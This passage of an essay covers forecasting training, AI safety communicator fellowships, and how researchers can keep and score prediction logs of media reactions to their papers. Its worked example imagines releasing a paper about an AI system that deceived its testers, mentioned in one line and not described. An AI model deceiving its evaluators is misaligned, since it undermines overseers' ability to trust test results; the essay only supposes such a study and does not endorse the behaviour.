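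The benefit of training is less certain than these results suggest. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 new forecasters who had received the project's training with 199 who had not. The trained group reasoned more in the way the training recommended but was not significantly more accurate. Other researchers reanalysed the project's first two years, controlling for further variables. In their best-fitting models, the effects of training and teams mostly shrank or disappeared, and some reversed.

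*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) gives evidence from a different programme that training improves accuracy. Some participants took about 30 minutes of training, while others read popular articles about forecasting with no practical tips. The trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat an untrained one about 65 percent of the time. This is a large improvement for so little training, so a group that wants better forecasts loses little by trying it.

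### Would the training help with reactions to research?

Nobody seems to have run a similar tournament on reactions to research of any kind. But the habit of starting from a base rate should carry over easily, even for a researcher who feels her paper is unlike any other.

Forecasters in the tournament could also update their answers for months, an advantage that may not carry over. Their scores improved greatly as news came in, but a researcher deciding whether to publish has to forecast before there is any news, so the first-week scores are the fairer guide. In that week, untrained people working alone scored 0.44, not far from the 0.50 anyone could get by always answering 50 percent, though the comparison is rough because some questions had more than two possible answers. Trained teams scored 0.35, which suggests that some skill is possible even early on.

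The organizers also supplied clear questions about events the volunteers could hardly affect, such as whether Berlusconi would resign. AI risk researchers would have to write their own questions, and they can affect the answers, for example by calling a reporter. Training won't help with questions that nobody can settle, and questions about persuasion and backlash are usually of this kind. Forecasting training would probably help most with predicting media coverage.

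### What AI safety fellowships teach

The AI safety field has begun to train communicators, though not forecasters. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week residential programme in San Francisco for people who make online content about AI safety, ran in early 2026. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by one of the fellowship's founders, 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. Many fellows at least doubled their audience, and 60 percent later received funding or contracts from organizations in the field. *Meet the Fellows* introduces a second group of 14.

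Plz Don't Kill Us, a rival programme, brought nearly 60 creators to Berkeley for July 2026. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that fellows had to post a short video every day or leave, though the organizers insisted that the videos needn't be about AI. One fellow's video disputing claims about data centres' water use drew more than 6 million views. Most fellows had no viral video, and the organizers had not yet done a full review.

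Both programmes mainly count output and reach. An organizer of Plz Don't Kill Us hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. Mox justified its own proposed three-month fellowship with an estimate that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing.

These figures don't show whether viewers believed what they saw or whether it was true. Fick and colleagues mention a TED talk on "power posing", the idea that a confident posture makes people more confident. The talk had more than 74 million views by June 2025, even though scientists consider the claim highly questionable. A fellowship that judged its members by views would have counted it as a great success.

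As places to learn forecasting, though, the fellowships nearly meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because fellows post often and see the results within a day or so. Frame's founder advises creators to make more videos, test more hypotheses and get feedback sooner. But unless fellows write down their predictions, hindsight bias can distort what they learn. If every fellow at Plz Don't Kill Us had predicted before each post whether it would beat their own median, they could have made about 1,800 scored forecasts over the month.

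Fellows who learned to predict views on TikTok might have learned nothing about how newspapers react. A house full of people who worry about AI is also a poor place to learn how strangers react. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one that argued against taking extinction risk seriously, although an organizer said he would have encouraged it. One fellow, an opera singer, sensed an "automatic ick" among her friends at home whenever AI came up. She may have been better able than the organizers to predict how people like her friends would respond.

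### Keeping a prediction log

A researcher can create some of the missing feedback by keeping a log of her predictions. The next table shows what she might write before releasing a hypothetical paper about an AI system that deceived its testers.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Press release on 3 March, with personal emails to six reporters |
| Comparison | 10 of the press office's last 40 computing releases led to a national story |
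| Coverage | 30 percent chance that at least one of ten listed outlets runs a story within 30 days |
| Reach | 55 percent chance that the thread gets more views in a week than the median of the account's last 20 threads |
| Accuracy | If there are stories, 60 percent chance that most of them mention the artificial setting in the headline or first three paragraphs |
| Persuasive effect | 70 percent chance that the summary raises concern by less than 2 points out of 100 in a randomized pretest |
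| Hostile response | 5 percent chance that a member of Congress criticizes the paper by name within 90 days |
| Reason | "Two of the six reporters covered our last paper, but a big product launch is due that week" |

The researcher should write the publicity plan before making forecasts, because they depend on it. If she later emails twenty reporters instead of six, she should note the change and make a new forecast. A colleague who isn't involved in the publicity should also forecast separately, since he can't make his own predictions come true. They can then discuss the paper and record new forecasts, to learn over time whether discussion helps.

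Coverage needs a strict definition, or a passing mention in a newsletter can make a failed forecast count as a success. The researcher should list the outlets by name and count a story only if it describes a finding and identifies the paper or one of its authors. Twenty websites that reprint the same agency story should count as one story, and paid articles shouldn't count.

**Backlash** is harder to define, but Klein's premortem method can help. Everyone involved imagines that the release has been a disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. Some of the reasons will be events that anyone could check, such as a co-author asking to remove their name or a laboratory refusing further access to its models. The researcher can give each of these events a probability and a deadline, though these forecasts cover specific hostile responses rather than backlash as a whole.

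She should also fix the scoring dates in advance. A week is long enough for views on social media, 30 days for news coverage and its accuracy, and 90 days for most hostile responses. Damage to funding or trust may take a year to appear. On each date, someone who did not write the paper should apply the written rules, even if a big story breaks the next day.

The forecaster should email a copy of her prediction log to a colleague before a paper's release, so that she can't later misremember what she predicted. The log should otherwise stay private, because the media could report that researchers expected outrage. She should also log predictions for papers she decides not to publicize. If she records only those she promotes, she won't learn how often she wrongly expected a paper to be ignored.

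### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a researcher answers yes-or-no questions about reactions and is right 60 percent of the time, while a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. She wants a test that a coin would pass only 5 percent of the time and that she would pass 80 percent of the time. The number of forecasts she needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

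The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. To pass, she would need to get about 87 of the 153 forecasts right. With only 20 forecasts, she would need to get 15 right, and her chance of doing so would be about 13 percent.

The number depends heavily on how good she is.

| True accuracy | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 |
| 60% | About 150 |
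| 65% | About 70 |
| 70% | About 40 |

Comparing predictions with coin flips is a fair test only if "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. This is true of the question about beating the account's median and of the question of which of two threads will get more views. For rarer events, such as mainstream coverage, the researcher should use the skill score described earlier, with the base rate as the reference.

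A researcher who publishes four papers a year and makes one such forecast for each would need 38 years to make 153. She could make several forecasts about each paper, but they would tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a paper released on the day of a major election will probably fall short of her forecasts for coverage, views and other measures.

Researchers therefore have to pool their records. Twenty people with four papers each would produce 160 forecasts in two years. If some of them are better forecasters than others, the answers from any one person will be correlated, and the group will need more. With a correlation of 0.1 and eight forecasts each, the requirement rises by a factor of

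1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

which makes it about 260 forecasts, or a little over three years' work for the twenty. (By then each person would have contributed more than eight, so the true figure is somewhat higher.) Even then they would know only whether the group as a whole can beat a coin. To identify its best forecaster with the same confidence, they would need about 150 forecasts from each person.

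A shared log could improve everyone's forecasts sooner than that, because systematic errors show up in pooled data. Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2025), in *Modeling differences in compensatory and non-compensatory biases in geopolitical forecasts*, distinguish two kinds of error. Some forecasters err in the same direction at every probability. If they always overestimate the chance of coverage, for example, they should lower all their probabilities. Others err in opposite directions at high and low probabilities. If they put likely events too high and unlikely ones too low, they should move their probabilities towards the middle.
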